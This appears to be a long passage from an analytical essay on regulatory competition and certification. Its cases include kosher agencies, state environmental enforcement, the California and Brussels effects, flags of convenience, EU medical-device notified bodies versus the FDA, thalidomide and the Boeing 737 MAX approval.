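Kosher food is the strongest example of rival certifiers keeping standards high even though the companies they inspect pay them. More than 300 private agencies certify that food sold in the United States meets Jewish dietary law. *Kosher* (2013), by the law professor Timothy Lytton, describes how the system recovered from the early twentieth century, when the kosher meat trade was notorious for fraud, price-fixing and even murder. Independent agencies later adopted common standards, used trained inspectors and checked one another's work.

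In this market, a small group of strict customers can raise the standard for a much larger group. Religious Jews make up only about 8 percent of the 12 million Americans who buy food because it is kosher. Suppose a biscuit maker can sell $8 million of biscuits a year to people who accept any kosher symbol, and $2 million more to people who accept only a strict agency's symbol. At a 20 percent profit margin, the strict symbol adds $400,000 a year in profit. The company will pay up to that much more for stricter inspection, even though most of its customers would not notice the difference.

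Agencies also have a reason to watch their rivals. A biscuit may contain flavourings, oils and emulsifiers that several other agencies have certified, and if one of those approvals is wrong, the biscuit is not kosher. An agency can refuse ingredients that a lax rival has approved, which makes the rival's symbol less valuable to food companies. This works as a private form of overlapping regulation, because a product has to satisfy every agency in its supply chain.

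The largest kosher agency, the Orthodox Union, collects the company's fee and pays the inspector itself, so the inspector doesn't depend directly on the factory for wages. The agency still depends on the factory's business, however. Many inspectors also believe in the rules they enforce, and they live among people who would be appalled to learn they had cheated.

These conditions are unusual. The customers who care most can see the certifier's symbol on the packet and buy something else, and they bear most of the harm from a mistake. Someone who breathes the exhaust of a badly tested car has no such choice. Lytton's evidence is also historical. It is good evidence that competing certifiers can build and keep a reputation for strictness, but it includes nothing like Gujarat's re-checks to measure how often today's certifiers are wrong.

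### When paying for a choice of inspector improves accuracy

Letting firms choose and pay their inspector tends to improve accuracy when the firm must convince someone who can tell inspectors apart and would reject a lax one's approval. This is why a financially strong insurer wants a demanding rating agency, and a biscuit maker wants a strict rabbi to certify its biscuits as kosher. Choice tends to reduce accuracy when the firm only needs a certificate and every inspector's certificate has the same legal force. For example, a driver gains nothing from a rigorous emissions test, since a pass from the most lenient garage is just as valid.

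Governments can change which of these situations a firm is in. They could publish each inspector's error rate so that customers and insurers know which approvals to trust. That requires an independent way to find the errors, such as re-checking a sample of the inspector's work. Re-checks work well for a chimney, which engineers can sample again ten days later, but less well for a bond rating, which may take years to prove wrong. Publishing pass rates would be cheaper but could mislead, because a garage that passes nearly every car may be lenient or may have customers with new cars.

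Taking the choice away from firms is more direct, but someone then has to set the fee. If the fee is too low, inspectors may skip tests, as many of Gujarat's hired auditors apparently did. Frequent reassignment is also wasteful when an inspector needs a long time to understand each client. For financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, so the auditor has time to learn the company's books.

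Rules that only restrict payment, such as the ban in California's SB 813 on fees that depend on the result, are weaker. New York's garages charged the same fixed price whether a car passed or failed, but still became more lenient when they had more rivals.

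## Whether governments lower safety standards to attract business or copy stricter ones

Switching to a more lenient government may require a company to move a factory, which is harder than a driver going to a more lenient garage across the street. Governments also sometimes copy one another's stricter rules instead of undercutting them. Whether standards fall or rise depends largely on whether a rule applies where a company makes its product or where it sells it.

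### Two conditions that rarely hold together

Legal scholars have mostly assumed that governments race to the bottom, while economists and political scientists have been more sceptical. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, environmental, company and financial regulation. A race requires firms to cross borders because regulation costs less elsewhere, and governments to write their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that these two conditions rarely hold together. More often, each jurisdiction's own politics led to different rules, as among Tiebout's towns. Where rules did converge, governments had usually agreed on a common standard or copied one another.

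The survey grew out of an exchange at a 2008 conference. Congressman Barney Frank, who later helped draft the Dodd-Frank Act, said businesses fought new rules by warning that the cost would force them to leave. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux asked whether Congress could tell which warnings were real, and Frank replied that it needed scholars to help with that. In *Antitrust Regulation*, Lamoreaux recalls that she and Bruce Carruthers were surprised to find so few actual races. Even the most cited one, which New Jersey started in 1889 by offering companies attractive charters, turned out to be overstated.

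A firm can win weaker rules by threatening to leave, even if it is bluffing. Suppose weakening a rule would cost a state's residents $10 million and losing a factory would cost them $50 million. Weakening the rule is worthwhile if the chance of otherwise losing the factory is above 20 percent, so officials who can't tell whether the firm is bluffing may give in. They may also drop a rule they had planned, an effect known as regulatory chill. Researchers have trouble counting rules that nobody adopted, so they probably miss some of this effect.

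The survey's findings are also more reassuring about factories than about charters, which cost less to change. If laxer rules would save a company $2 million a year, moving a plant for $40 million would take 20 years to pay off. Filing a $500,000 application for the same saving would pay off in three months. American banks' charter changes show that firms do shop around for regulators when switching is cheap.

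### Pollution enforcement in American states

States enforce many federal pollution laws, so a state can try to attract industry by inspecting less, without changing any published limit. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) tested whether states do this. He used yearly records of how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000 to check whether each state's effort changed with that of the states it competed with for investment.

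If states race to the bottom, they should match a rival's cuts in enforcement but not its increases. Suppose two rival states each carry out 100 inspections a year. If one cuts back to 80, the other should follow, but if one goes up to 120, the other should stay at 100 and keep its new advantage. Konisky found that states clearly did react to their rivals, but that some matched increases as well as cuts, even though becoming stricter should have made them less attractive to industry. For his doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, he also surveyed senior officials in state environmental agencies, and their answers supported the finding that states respond to one another.

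Other researchers have found races in each direction. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, studied how states enforced surface mining rules. As a race to the bottom predicts, states adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was laxer. Fredriksson and Millimet found the reverse in manufacturers' spending on pollution control. States followed neighbours that had started out stricter, usually within two years, and ignored those that had started out laxer.

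Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, suspected that these averages hid a race to the bottom among the most vulnerable states. He expected these to be states with small, slow-growing or heavily polluting economies, or with industries that could easily move. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for it was modest. In several of his tests, the only states that responded to rivals were those he had expected to be least vulnerable.

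Konisky cites a growing number of studies showing that firms prefer places with laxer pollution rules, all else being equal. The theory's weaker claim is that governments relax their rules in response, and voters may be part of the reason. In surveys from 1996 to 2000, Americans rated their views from 1 (business needs much tougher environmental regulation) to 7 (regulation is already too great a burden). The average was 3.23, slightly on the side of tougher rules.

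However, Swire argues that competition among states would cause significant failures if Congress repealed federal minimum standards. Konisky's results can't refute him, because all these states were working under those standards.

### How a large market spreads its rules

A company can escape a limit on factory smoke by moving the factory, because the limit applies only where the factory stands. Moving doesn't help it avoid a limit on car exhaust, which applies where the company sells the car. Scholars call the first kind of limit a process standard and the second a product standard. World Trade Organization rules allow a country to keep out imports that fail its environmental product standards, so a company has to meet those standards to sell there.

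The political scientist David Vogel used car exhaust to explain what he called the California effect. California's market is too big for foreign carmakers to abandon, so they pay to develop cleaner cars to meet its strict standards. At home, they compete with local carmakers that still sell dirtier, cheaper cars. A strict rule at home would remove that disadvantage, so the exporters lobby for one. Their government gets cleaner air with the support of part of the industry.

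Exporters may also sell the cleaner car everywhere without any new law. Suppose the equipment costs $300 a car and a separate, dirtier design for lax markets would cost $20 million a year. A company that sells 50,000 cars a year in lax markets would spend $15 million fitting them with the equipment, so building only the clean design would be cheaper. At 100,000 cars, the equipment would cost $30 million, and the company would keep two designs. A strict standard therefore spreads more easily when the strict market accounts for most of a company's sales.

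Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, described a similar Brussels effect in 2012, in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide. She gives five conditions for it. The market must be large, and its government must be able to enforce rules and willing to make them strict. The rules must also cover something that can't easily leave, such as European consumers, and it must be costly for a company to treat one market differently from the rest. Software can often fail to meet the last condition, because a website can detect where a visitor is and give Europeans privacy options that it withholds from everyone else.

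A strict rule can also create companies that profit from it. California has required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles or buy credits from firms that exceed their targets. Tesla, which sells only electric cars, made substantial profits from selling credits. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, thinks it is no coincidence that the company started in California (ICCT, 2017). Such a company has reason to want other governments to adopt the same rule.

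The California effect seems to be much weaker for factories. A factory in Ohio doesn't have to meet California's smoke limits to sell its goods in California. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at companies' total spending in each state on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor influence on the other states.

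Rules also spread when governments copy each other without pressure from exporters, or agree on a common standard. Fox's *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism* argues that there is only a modest race to the bottom in competition law, alongside a race among governments to have the law that the rest of the world copies. In 24 mostly European countries, formal agreements such as EU law seem to have done more than trade to make environmental rules more alike.

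### The evidence from car emissions

In 1970 the United States ordered cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from new cars. Japan exported many cars there and soon tightened its own rules. Japan's full standards took effect in 1978, five years before the much-delayed American ones. Germany and Britain, the other large exporters, wanted Europe to adopt the American limits too. France sold few cars in the United States and vetoed the idea, so Europe settled for weaker limits.

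Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, recounts this history and tests whether exports had the same effect elsewhere. Only the United States and Japan had adopted comprehensive standards by 1976. By 2009, 67 countries had, including 36 developing countries, although no treaty required it. Using data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000, Saikawa estimated what made a country without standards more likely to adopt them the following year.

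Countries were more likely to adopt standards if more of their car exports went to places that already had them. They were also more likely to do so if their exporters had few foreign markets and only a small share of each, which left them more exposed to competitors. Domestic pollution made no detectable difference, though Saikawa had to estimate it from carbon dioxide emissions. Imitation probably mattered too, since countries were more likely to adopt standards as the number of countries with them grew, and if they belonged to more international environmental organisations.

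Strict standards did not appear to hurt exports. Car exports from one country to another were roughly twice as high when both had standards as when only the exporter did. The standards may not have caused the extra sales, since a government building a modern car industry might adopt standards and expand exports at the same time. In lower-middle-income countries, exporters with standards also sold more, but whether the importing country had them made no clear difference.

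Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, graded the car emission standards of up to 147 developing countries from 0 (no serious standard) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4, which the EU had introduced in 2005). Countries that exported more cars and parts to strict markets had stricter standards. A typical increase in those exports (one standard deviation) raised the odds of having a standard one grade stricter by 90 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 66 percent.

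The same link appeared when Perkins and Neumayer followed each country from 1993 to 2008, so a fixed national difference is less likely to explain it. They also found stricter rules in countries with more foreign investment in their car industries, but that result disappeared in the comparison over time, which used poor investment data. Both pairs of findings concern product standards, and Perkins and Neumayer say the case for a race to the bottom is more persuasive for process standards.

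China adopted European standards in 2000, for reasons that are disputed. Managers and officials told Saikawa that firms with cleaner technology had lobbied for the standards, despite strong opposition from other domestic carmakers. In *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, she and Johannes Urpelainen argue that export pressure can't explain the decision, because China's local manufacturers could not compete abroad. They suggest that a developing country may adopt strict standards to make foreign investors bring better technology.

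All these studies count laws, and a government can copy a law without enforcing it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. European authorities had approved the cars. The fraud came out in 2015, after researchers measured exhaust on the road and California regulators and the EPA pressed the company to explain the results.

### California's power depends on Congress

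The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. It makes an exception for California, which was regulating exhaust before the federal government did. California must ask the EPA for a waiver each time it sets new standards, and the EPA can refuse only on a few specific grounds, such as finding that the state doesn't need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of American standards instead of 50, and each state that adopts California's gives them more reason to build cars that comply.

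In December 2024 the EPA granted California a waiver for a rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars in the state by 2035. Eleven other states had adopted the rule. The following spring Congress voted to cancel this waiver and two others for trucks, using a law that lets a simple majority overturn recent agency rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the law did not cover waivers. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

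In 2023, truck makers agreed to follow California's truck standards even if a court struck them down. In August 2025, four of them sued to get out of the agreement, and the federal government joined the case on their side. That October, a federal judge temporarily barred California from enforcing the agreement. The companies still valued California's market, but the state had lost the legal power to require them to meet its standards to sell there.

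The EU's power is more secure than an American state's because no higher government can cancel the EU's product rules, whereas the federal government can preempt a state's rules however many customers the state has. Preemption can therefore stop states from copying stricter standards as easily as it can stop them from lowering standards to attract business.

### Ships that choose their flag

Shipping combines competing and overlapping regulators. Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies is responsible for checking that it is safe. Many countries register foreign owners' ships for a fee, so an owner in Greece can choose Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands without relocating. Those three countries register over 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity.

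If only the country of registration checked a ship's safety, owners could avoid stricter standards by registering in the most lenient country. After the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, European governments began to coordinate a second check. Under an agreement that 14 countries signed in Paris in 1982, those countries inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain any with dangerous defects, so an owner who chooses a lenient registry still can't choose who inspects the ship where it unloads. Other regions later made similar agreements.

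The Paris group also ranks flags by how often its inspectors detain their ships. Its traditional method sorts them into white, grey and black lists, using a yardstick of 7 detentions per 100 inspections and a margin for luck. If inspectors check a flag's ships *N* times in three years, the limits are

0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. With 100 inspections, a flag goes on the black list at 12 or more detentions and on the white list at 2 or fewer. With 1,000 inspections, the limits are 84 and 56. A small registry therefore needs a more extreme detention rate before inspectors treat it as good or bad.

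The lists give owners a reason to pick a demanding registry. Inspectors visit ships less often if they fly a flag with a good record and look safe in other ways. Suppose a better flag cuts a ship's inspections from two a year to one every two years, and each inspection costs the owner $20,000 in lost time. The owner then saves $30,000 a year and will pay up to that much more for the better flag. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, once known for lax oversight, have long been on the white list.

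Ship detentions in the Paris Memorandum region fell from more than 9 percent of inspections in 2000 to around 4 percent in the early 2020s. Ships may have become safer, but owners may also have learned what inspectors look for or sent their worst ships to other regions. Registries are also hard to compare directly, because one with old ships will have more detentions than an equally careful one with new ships.

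Port inspection has little effect on ships that avoid the ports where it is strict. Sanctions on Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil created a large fleet of ageing tankers that trade mainly with willing buyers. Under Western pressure, established registries expelled many of these tankers. Some moved to weaker registries, and a growing number now sail under false flags. Fraudsters have sold certificates in the names of countries that never authorised them, including landlocked ones. When American forces seized the tanker *Skipper* near Venezuela in December 2025, Guyana announced that the ship had been flying its flag without permission.

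A ship under a false flag has no regulator and probably no valid insurance. Tankers under false flags still pass other countries' coasts, where a spill would harm people who had no part in the trade. Expelling bad ships improves a registry's record, but it makes the sea safer only if somebody stops those ships from sailing without a genuine flag. Licensed private regulators for AI would face a similar problem if a developer could present a worthless certificate and customers did not check it.

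### Copying what most others do

Many laws move towards what most places already have. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, gives four reasons for this among American states. A state that copies others learns from their experience, gives companies rules they already know, keeps its rules compatible with its neighbours', and attracts less attention from Congress. California's lost waivers illustrate the last reason, since its car rule was far from the national norm.

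Magnuson illustrates the idea with a game between two states. Each can undercut the other's law, copy the usual law or try to improve on it. These are one state's payoffs:

| | Other state undercuts | Other state copies | Other state improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| It undercuts | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| It copies | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It improves | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Copying is never worse than the alternatives, but improving does equally well if the other state improves too, so two ambitious states could both stick with better laws. Magnuson chose the numbers to illustrate his argument rather than measuring them. The game shows that states will copy if the benefits of fitting in are large enough, but not how often they are.

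His main example is the limited liability company, a type of business that protects its owners from its debts without having its profits taxed twice. Wyoming invented it in 1977, and few states followed until the federal tax agency confirmed the tax treatment in 1988. Eighteen states had such laws by 1992, and all 50 had them by 1996. On a typical question, about 62 percent of the states had adopted the same provision. The speed suggests that states copied each other, but they may also have done so because the law was good or because businesses demanded it.

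The "middle" in this theory is wherever most states are, which may be too strict or too lax. The first few laws on a subject are therefore unusually important, because once many states have copied a mediocre rule, a state that wants a better one has to accept the disadvantages of being different. States also experiment less, and companies and residents have less to gain from moving. But a state that copies its neighbours is not trying to undercut them.

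### What pushes standards down, up or to the middle

Konisky cites the political scientist Kathryn Harrison's account of when a government will give way to a company. It depends on how believable the company's threat to leave is, how much its departure would hurt, and how much political support the government would lose by relaxing the rule. Downward pressure is therefore greatest when a firm can switch regulators by filing paperwork, pays a large share of the regulator's budget, and causes harm that voters elsewhere suffer or nobody notices. Most of these conditions held when Countrywide moved to the thrift office, but few hold for a steel mill next to a city.

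A strict market raises standards elsewhere only if its rules apply at the point of sale, companies can't afford to lose its business, and someone at the border or in the port can turn products away. It also helps if making one design for all markets is cheaper than making two. If companies can easily make a separate version, the strict market protects its own customers but changes little elsewhere. It also does little to prevent harm from products that never enter it. For example, a falsely flagged tanker can damage a coast where it never docks.

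Magnuson expects states to converge on the middle when a law is complex and the people it governs mostly want the same thing, because writing a new law is then risky and a familiar one will satisfy those people. He expects less convergence on subjects such as abortion and gun control, where voters in different states want different things. In either case, a national minimum limits how far states can undercut one another.

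## One agency against several: medical devices, thalidomide and the Boeing 737 MAX

Makers of heart stents, artificial hips and other medical devices often sell the same product in the United States and Europe. This allows a more direct comparison between a single regulator and competing ones than car or shipping rules do. The FDA approves high-risk devices for the American market. In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies do the same job. National governments license and audit them, and a manufacturer can choose any that covers its type of device. Once a notified body approves a device, the manufacturer can put a CE mark on it and sell it in every member country. More than 70 notified bodies were active when Grennan and Town (2020) compared the two systems in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*.

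### A hip that did not exist

In 2012 undercover reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph sought European approval for an imaginary hip replacement based on a model that its maker had recalled worldwide. Their dossier said that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. They approached 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The notified bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates, and charged between €2,750 and €50,000 for a certificate. Some would skip crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. A Hungarian one said its clients rarely if ever failed. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally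 approved the design, and that one varied its fee depending on whether the device passed.

These were sales conversations and provisional opinions, and a full review might have caught the problem. The reporters may also have sought out lenient bodies, but a manufacturer with a bad hip implant to sell would do the same. Even if 12 of the 14 had been strict, patients would have been no safer, because a manufacturer needs only one certificate to sell throughout the European market. All 14 worked under the same law, so a weak law can't explain why some offered an easier review than others.

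### Recalls on each side of the Atlantic

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 27 percent of the devices approved first in Europe (62 of 232) had been the subject of a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of those approved first in the United States (11 of 77). After adjusting for device type, company size and other differences, the rate was an estimated 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 6.2.

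That is a large difference, but the regulators' decisions may not explain all of it. Of the 232 Europe-first devices, 103 had no American approval. The FDA might have refused some of them, but manufacturers may never have submitted others. Manufacturers also decide where to apply first, and may take their riskier designs to Europe. The number of alerts also does not show how many patients were hurt.

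A single agency also misses many faults. Of 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023, 68 (35 percent) had been recalled by July 2025, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The figure isn't comparable with the European one because it covers only high-risk devices from a later period. Little in the evidence available before approval predicted which devices would be recalled, so even a careful reviewer needs good reporting from hospitals afterwards.

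European secrecy has made it very difficult for researchers to compare strict and lenient notified bodies directly. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes an attempt to learn more about 192 devices with safety problems in Britain, including which body had approved each one. Only four manufacturers supplied the information. Britain's regulator did not know exactly which high-risk devices were cleared for use, according to *Europeans are left to their own devices*, a BMJ article. Without this information, hospitals could not avoid devices approved by a lenient notified body, so a notified body had little to gain from a reputation for strictness.

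### What the extra American testing was worth

Earlier access can outweigh a higher risk if the new devices are good enough. Grennan and Town weighed the benefit against the risk for coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery, using prices and sales from nearly 800 hospitals between 2004 and 2013.

| Coronary stents | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of products on sale | 11 | 39 |
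| Products with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Typical number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Typical total length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

European doctors got new stents an average of 10 months before American doctors did, and four fifths of the European products never reached the United States. But European doctors were also less certain how well the stents worked. To estimate how much that uncertainty mattered, Grennan and Town compared two groups of stents already on sale in Europe, one in trials for American approval and one not. European doctors began to use the stents that were in trials more often and more steadily, as they would if the results reassured them. Their use of the other stents showed neither change.

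Grennan and Town estimated that requiring more testing would have raised the total benefit from stents in Europe by 3 to 7 percent, after counting the cost and delay. The best trial length was at least 16 or 17 months longer than Europe's, which is statistically indistinguishable from American policy. They also found that Europe would have lost 6.4 percent of its benefit if the United States had tested as little as Europe did, because European patients were relying on evidence that the American regulator had required.

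The estimates cover one product, used by specialists who follow the research closely, and leave out any effect on inventors at an earlier stage. Like Peltzman's figures on the 1962 drug law, they measure the effect of a stricter standard rather than the effect of competition between regulators. American law requires a high-risk device to be safe and effective. European law at the time required safety and performance, which manufacturers could usually show with smaller trials. A single European agency applying that law could have approved the same stents on the same evidence.

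Hwang and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of Europe's lower standard from the effect of letting manufacturers choose their certifier. The fake hip is better evidence about competition, but it doesn't show how many patients competition harmed. Together they suggest that Europe's system was too lenient, but they don't show how much of that leniency a single agency would have removed.

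### Breast implants and a stricter law

The French company PIP sold breast implants worldwide for almost two decades and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants (FDAnews, *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*, 2015). TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that certified them, maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, when they visited the factory after a rise in safety reports (Taylor Wessing, *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*).

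Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have caught the fraud. The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices. The company's own statement, *PIP breast implants* (2023), reports that German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions. But France's highest court overturned a ruling in the company's favour in 2018. A Paris appeals court later held the company partly liable because evidence from September 2006 onwards could have led it to check further. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* acknowledges this ruling but disputes it.

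Competition did not cause the fraud, and a public agency with the same limited duties might have missed it too. But a notified body that made surprise visits on its own initiative would have risked losing clients to rivals that made none. The practical remedy was to require every notified body to make such visits.

The EU did so in a new regulation in 2017. The PIP case heavily influenced it, according to Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. The regulation also requires more clinical evidence, and every notified body had to apply for a new licence. By March 2023, nearly two years after the regulation took effect, only 39 bodies held licences under it or the parallel rules for diagnostic tests. There were 53 by February 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability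 of medical devices* (2026).

This produced long queues. By April 2022 manufacturers had filed 6,188 applications and received 1,069 certificates. By February 2026 the totals were 32,898 and 18,010, although one application can lead to several certificates. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that reviews typically take 13 to 18 months. The EU repeatedly extended its deadlines for moving to the new rules because notified bodies lacked capacity, according to *Medical devices*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman.

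Competing regulators can have queues as bad as a monopoly's if governments license too few of them or each review takes much longer. The shortage of certifiers may have made leniency less tempting, since a certifier with a long waiting list can easily replace a lost client. Even so, notified bodies have refused only about 3 percent of applications. That does not prove they are lax, because many applications are still under review and manufacturers can withdraw weak ones.

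Nobody can say with confidence how many lives the stricter rules save. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* notes that German authorities received reports of only 184 device-related deaths from 2005 to 2015, probably far below the true number. The drawbacks are easier to see, because an official evaluation found unnecessary expense, bottlenecks and delays for patients, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission proposed simpler rules in December 2025.

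One change would end the five-year limit on certificates and have notified bodies review devices periodically, according to risk. Taylor (2026) reports in *Euro Roundup* that the notified bodies' association was asking for changes to this plan in July 2026. Its members have a financial interest in how often they check a device, but an expiry date also forces a new review. The Commission had also wanted to exempt devices from most of the EU's AI Act. The Parliament and member governments agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully covered, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, so a device that uses AI must meet both the AI Act and the medical device law.

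### Why Americans were spared thalidomide

European heart patients benefited because the FDA would not accept a CE mark as proof. Half a century earlier, the FDA's refusal to rely on foreign experience protected Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. The drug was on sale in more than 20 countries, including Britain and West Germany, while the FDA reviewed it from September 1960 to November 1961, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with deformities because their mothers had taken it.

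The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, at first objected to thalidomide because she thought the company, Richardson-Merrell, had not shown that it was safe, not because she thought it was unsafe, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The drug would go on sale automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days, but a request for more information could restart that period, and Kelsey made several. The company offered testimonials and references to the drug's use abroad, which she did not accept as proof, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it.

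Some of this was luck, since a busier or more trusting reviewer might have approved the drug. The FDA had seven full-time and four part-time staff to review every new drug, so an application could easily slip through. Thalidomide was only Kelsey's second application, and she had no backlog, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In December 1960, reports of nerve damage in patients gave her another reason to ask questions, though the drug became infamous for a different harm.

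The law also helped, because it put the burden of proof on the company, let the FDA extend the review and did not bind the agency to other countries' decisions. If the United States had automatically accepted drugs sold in Britain or West Germany, Kelsey's doubts would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

Thalidomide is evidence for letting countries decide separately, not for competing regulators, because the FDA was the only agency that could approve the drug for Americans. Suppose ten countries of equal size each have a 30 percent chance of approving a dangerous drug. If they decide independently, three approve it on average, and the chance that all ten do is about 0.0006 percent. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance that all ten approve it is 30 percent.

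On average, the same number of people are exposed at first whether one agency decides for every country or each country decides separately. With separate decisions, regulators that have not yet approved a drug can see whether it causes harm in the countries that have. But patients also wait longer for good drugs, as they did for beta-blockers.

### Many approvals of the 737 MAX, mostly one review

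A new airliner gets its main approval from the country where it was designed, so Boeing could not choose a lenient certifier as a European device maker could. The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 through delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's own engineers decide, on the agency's behalf, whether parts of a design meet the rules. An FAA office supervises the engineers and makes the decisions not delegated to them.

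Most aviation authorities delegate some work to manufacturers because they need the manufacturers' expertise. Delegation works only if the authority knows what needs checking. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that the FAA office had delegated a high share of the decisions, involved too few specialists, and knew too little about MCAS, a new software function, to judge it independently.

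MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It began as a fairly mild function and became much more aggressive during development, but the certification documents were not kept up to date. The pilots' manual omitted it, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it. The review also received reports of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA.

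Foreign authorities could have caught the problem, since each had to approve the aircraft for its own airlines. But a full certification takes a lot of work, about 160,000 hours for the Airbus A220, or roughly 90 people working for a year. Countries therefore do a shorter check, called validation, on aircraft that trusted partners have certified, according to the Canadian House of Commons' *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Accidents*.

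Canadian pilots tested the MAX in November 2016 and questioned how it behaved in a stall and why the autopilot had unexpectedly raised the nose. Transport Canada, the country's regulator, sent the FAA formal papers on both concerns. Transport Canada approved the aircraft in June 2017, before either concern was resolved, to avoid delaying Boeing's deliveries to Canadian airlines. Officials told the parliamentary committee that such papers were common and that a serious safety risk would have stopped the approval. Transport Canada had also asked about MCAS, but poor communication between Boeing and the FAA affected its review.

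An engineer from Pratt & Whitney Canada told the committee that it was very hard for a second regulator to find a risk that the manufacturer and the first regulator had not flagged. Suppose a foreign authority has time to re-examine 5 percent of an aircraft's systems. If it chooses them at random, it has a 5 percent chance of examining the dangerous one. If it examines only systems that the manufacturer has labelled hazardous, and the manufacturer has labelled the dangerous one minor, it will miss it. One witness thought that classifying MCAS as a minor risk was the central mistake. Regulators that relied on that classification were likely to make the same error, even though they were legally separate.

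### Who grounded the aircraft, and when

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, after a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. The FAA issued new emergency instructions for pilots nine days later. Canada went further and required pilots to memorise all five steps of the emergency procedure instead of two. No country grounded the aircraft at that point, even though the FAA estimated that without further action the fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. Transport Canada received the FAA's findings but did not ask for the detailed analysis until after a second crash.

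That Ethiopian Airlines crash happened on March 10, 2019. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the whole European Union followed on March 12, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on March 13, and the FAA grounded it a few hours later.

Each country could ban the aircraft without proving its case to the others, so the most cautious countries acted first, though they did not necessarily have better evidence. Canada's transport minister said that nobody could at first rule out pilot error or terrorism, and his department waited for satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths. Most of the world's MAX fleet was grounded before the United States acted.

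Those bans prevented only about two days of flying, and they came after both crashes, which killed 346 people. The regulators' separate powers made more difference to the repairs. In its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency says it drew its own conclusions and extended its investigation from MCAS to the entire flight control system. Canada pushed for simulator training and a way for pilots to turn off a distracting stall warning. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and Europe and Canada followed in January 2021.

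The crashes also changed how much the FAA delegates. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA a say over which company engineers act on its behalf, and bans interference with their work. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Taking turns is less risky here than among American bank supervisors, because the certificates cover individual aircraft and not the safety of the design.

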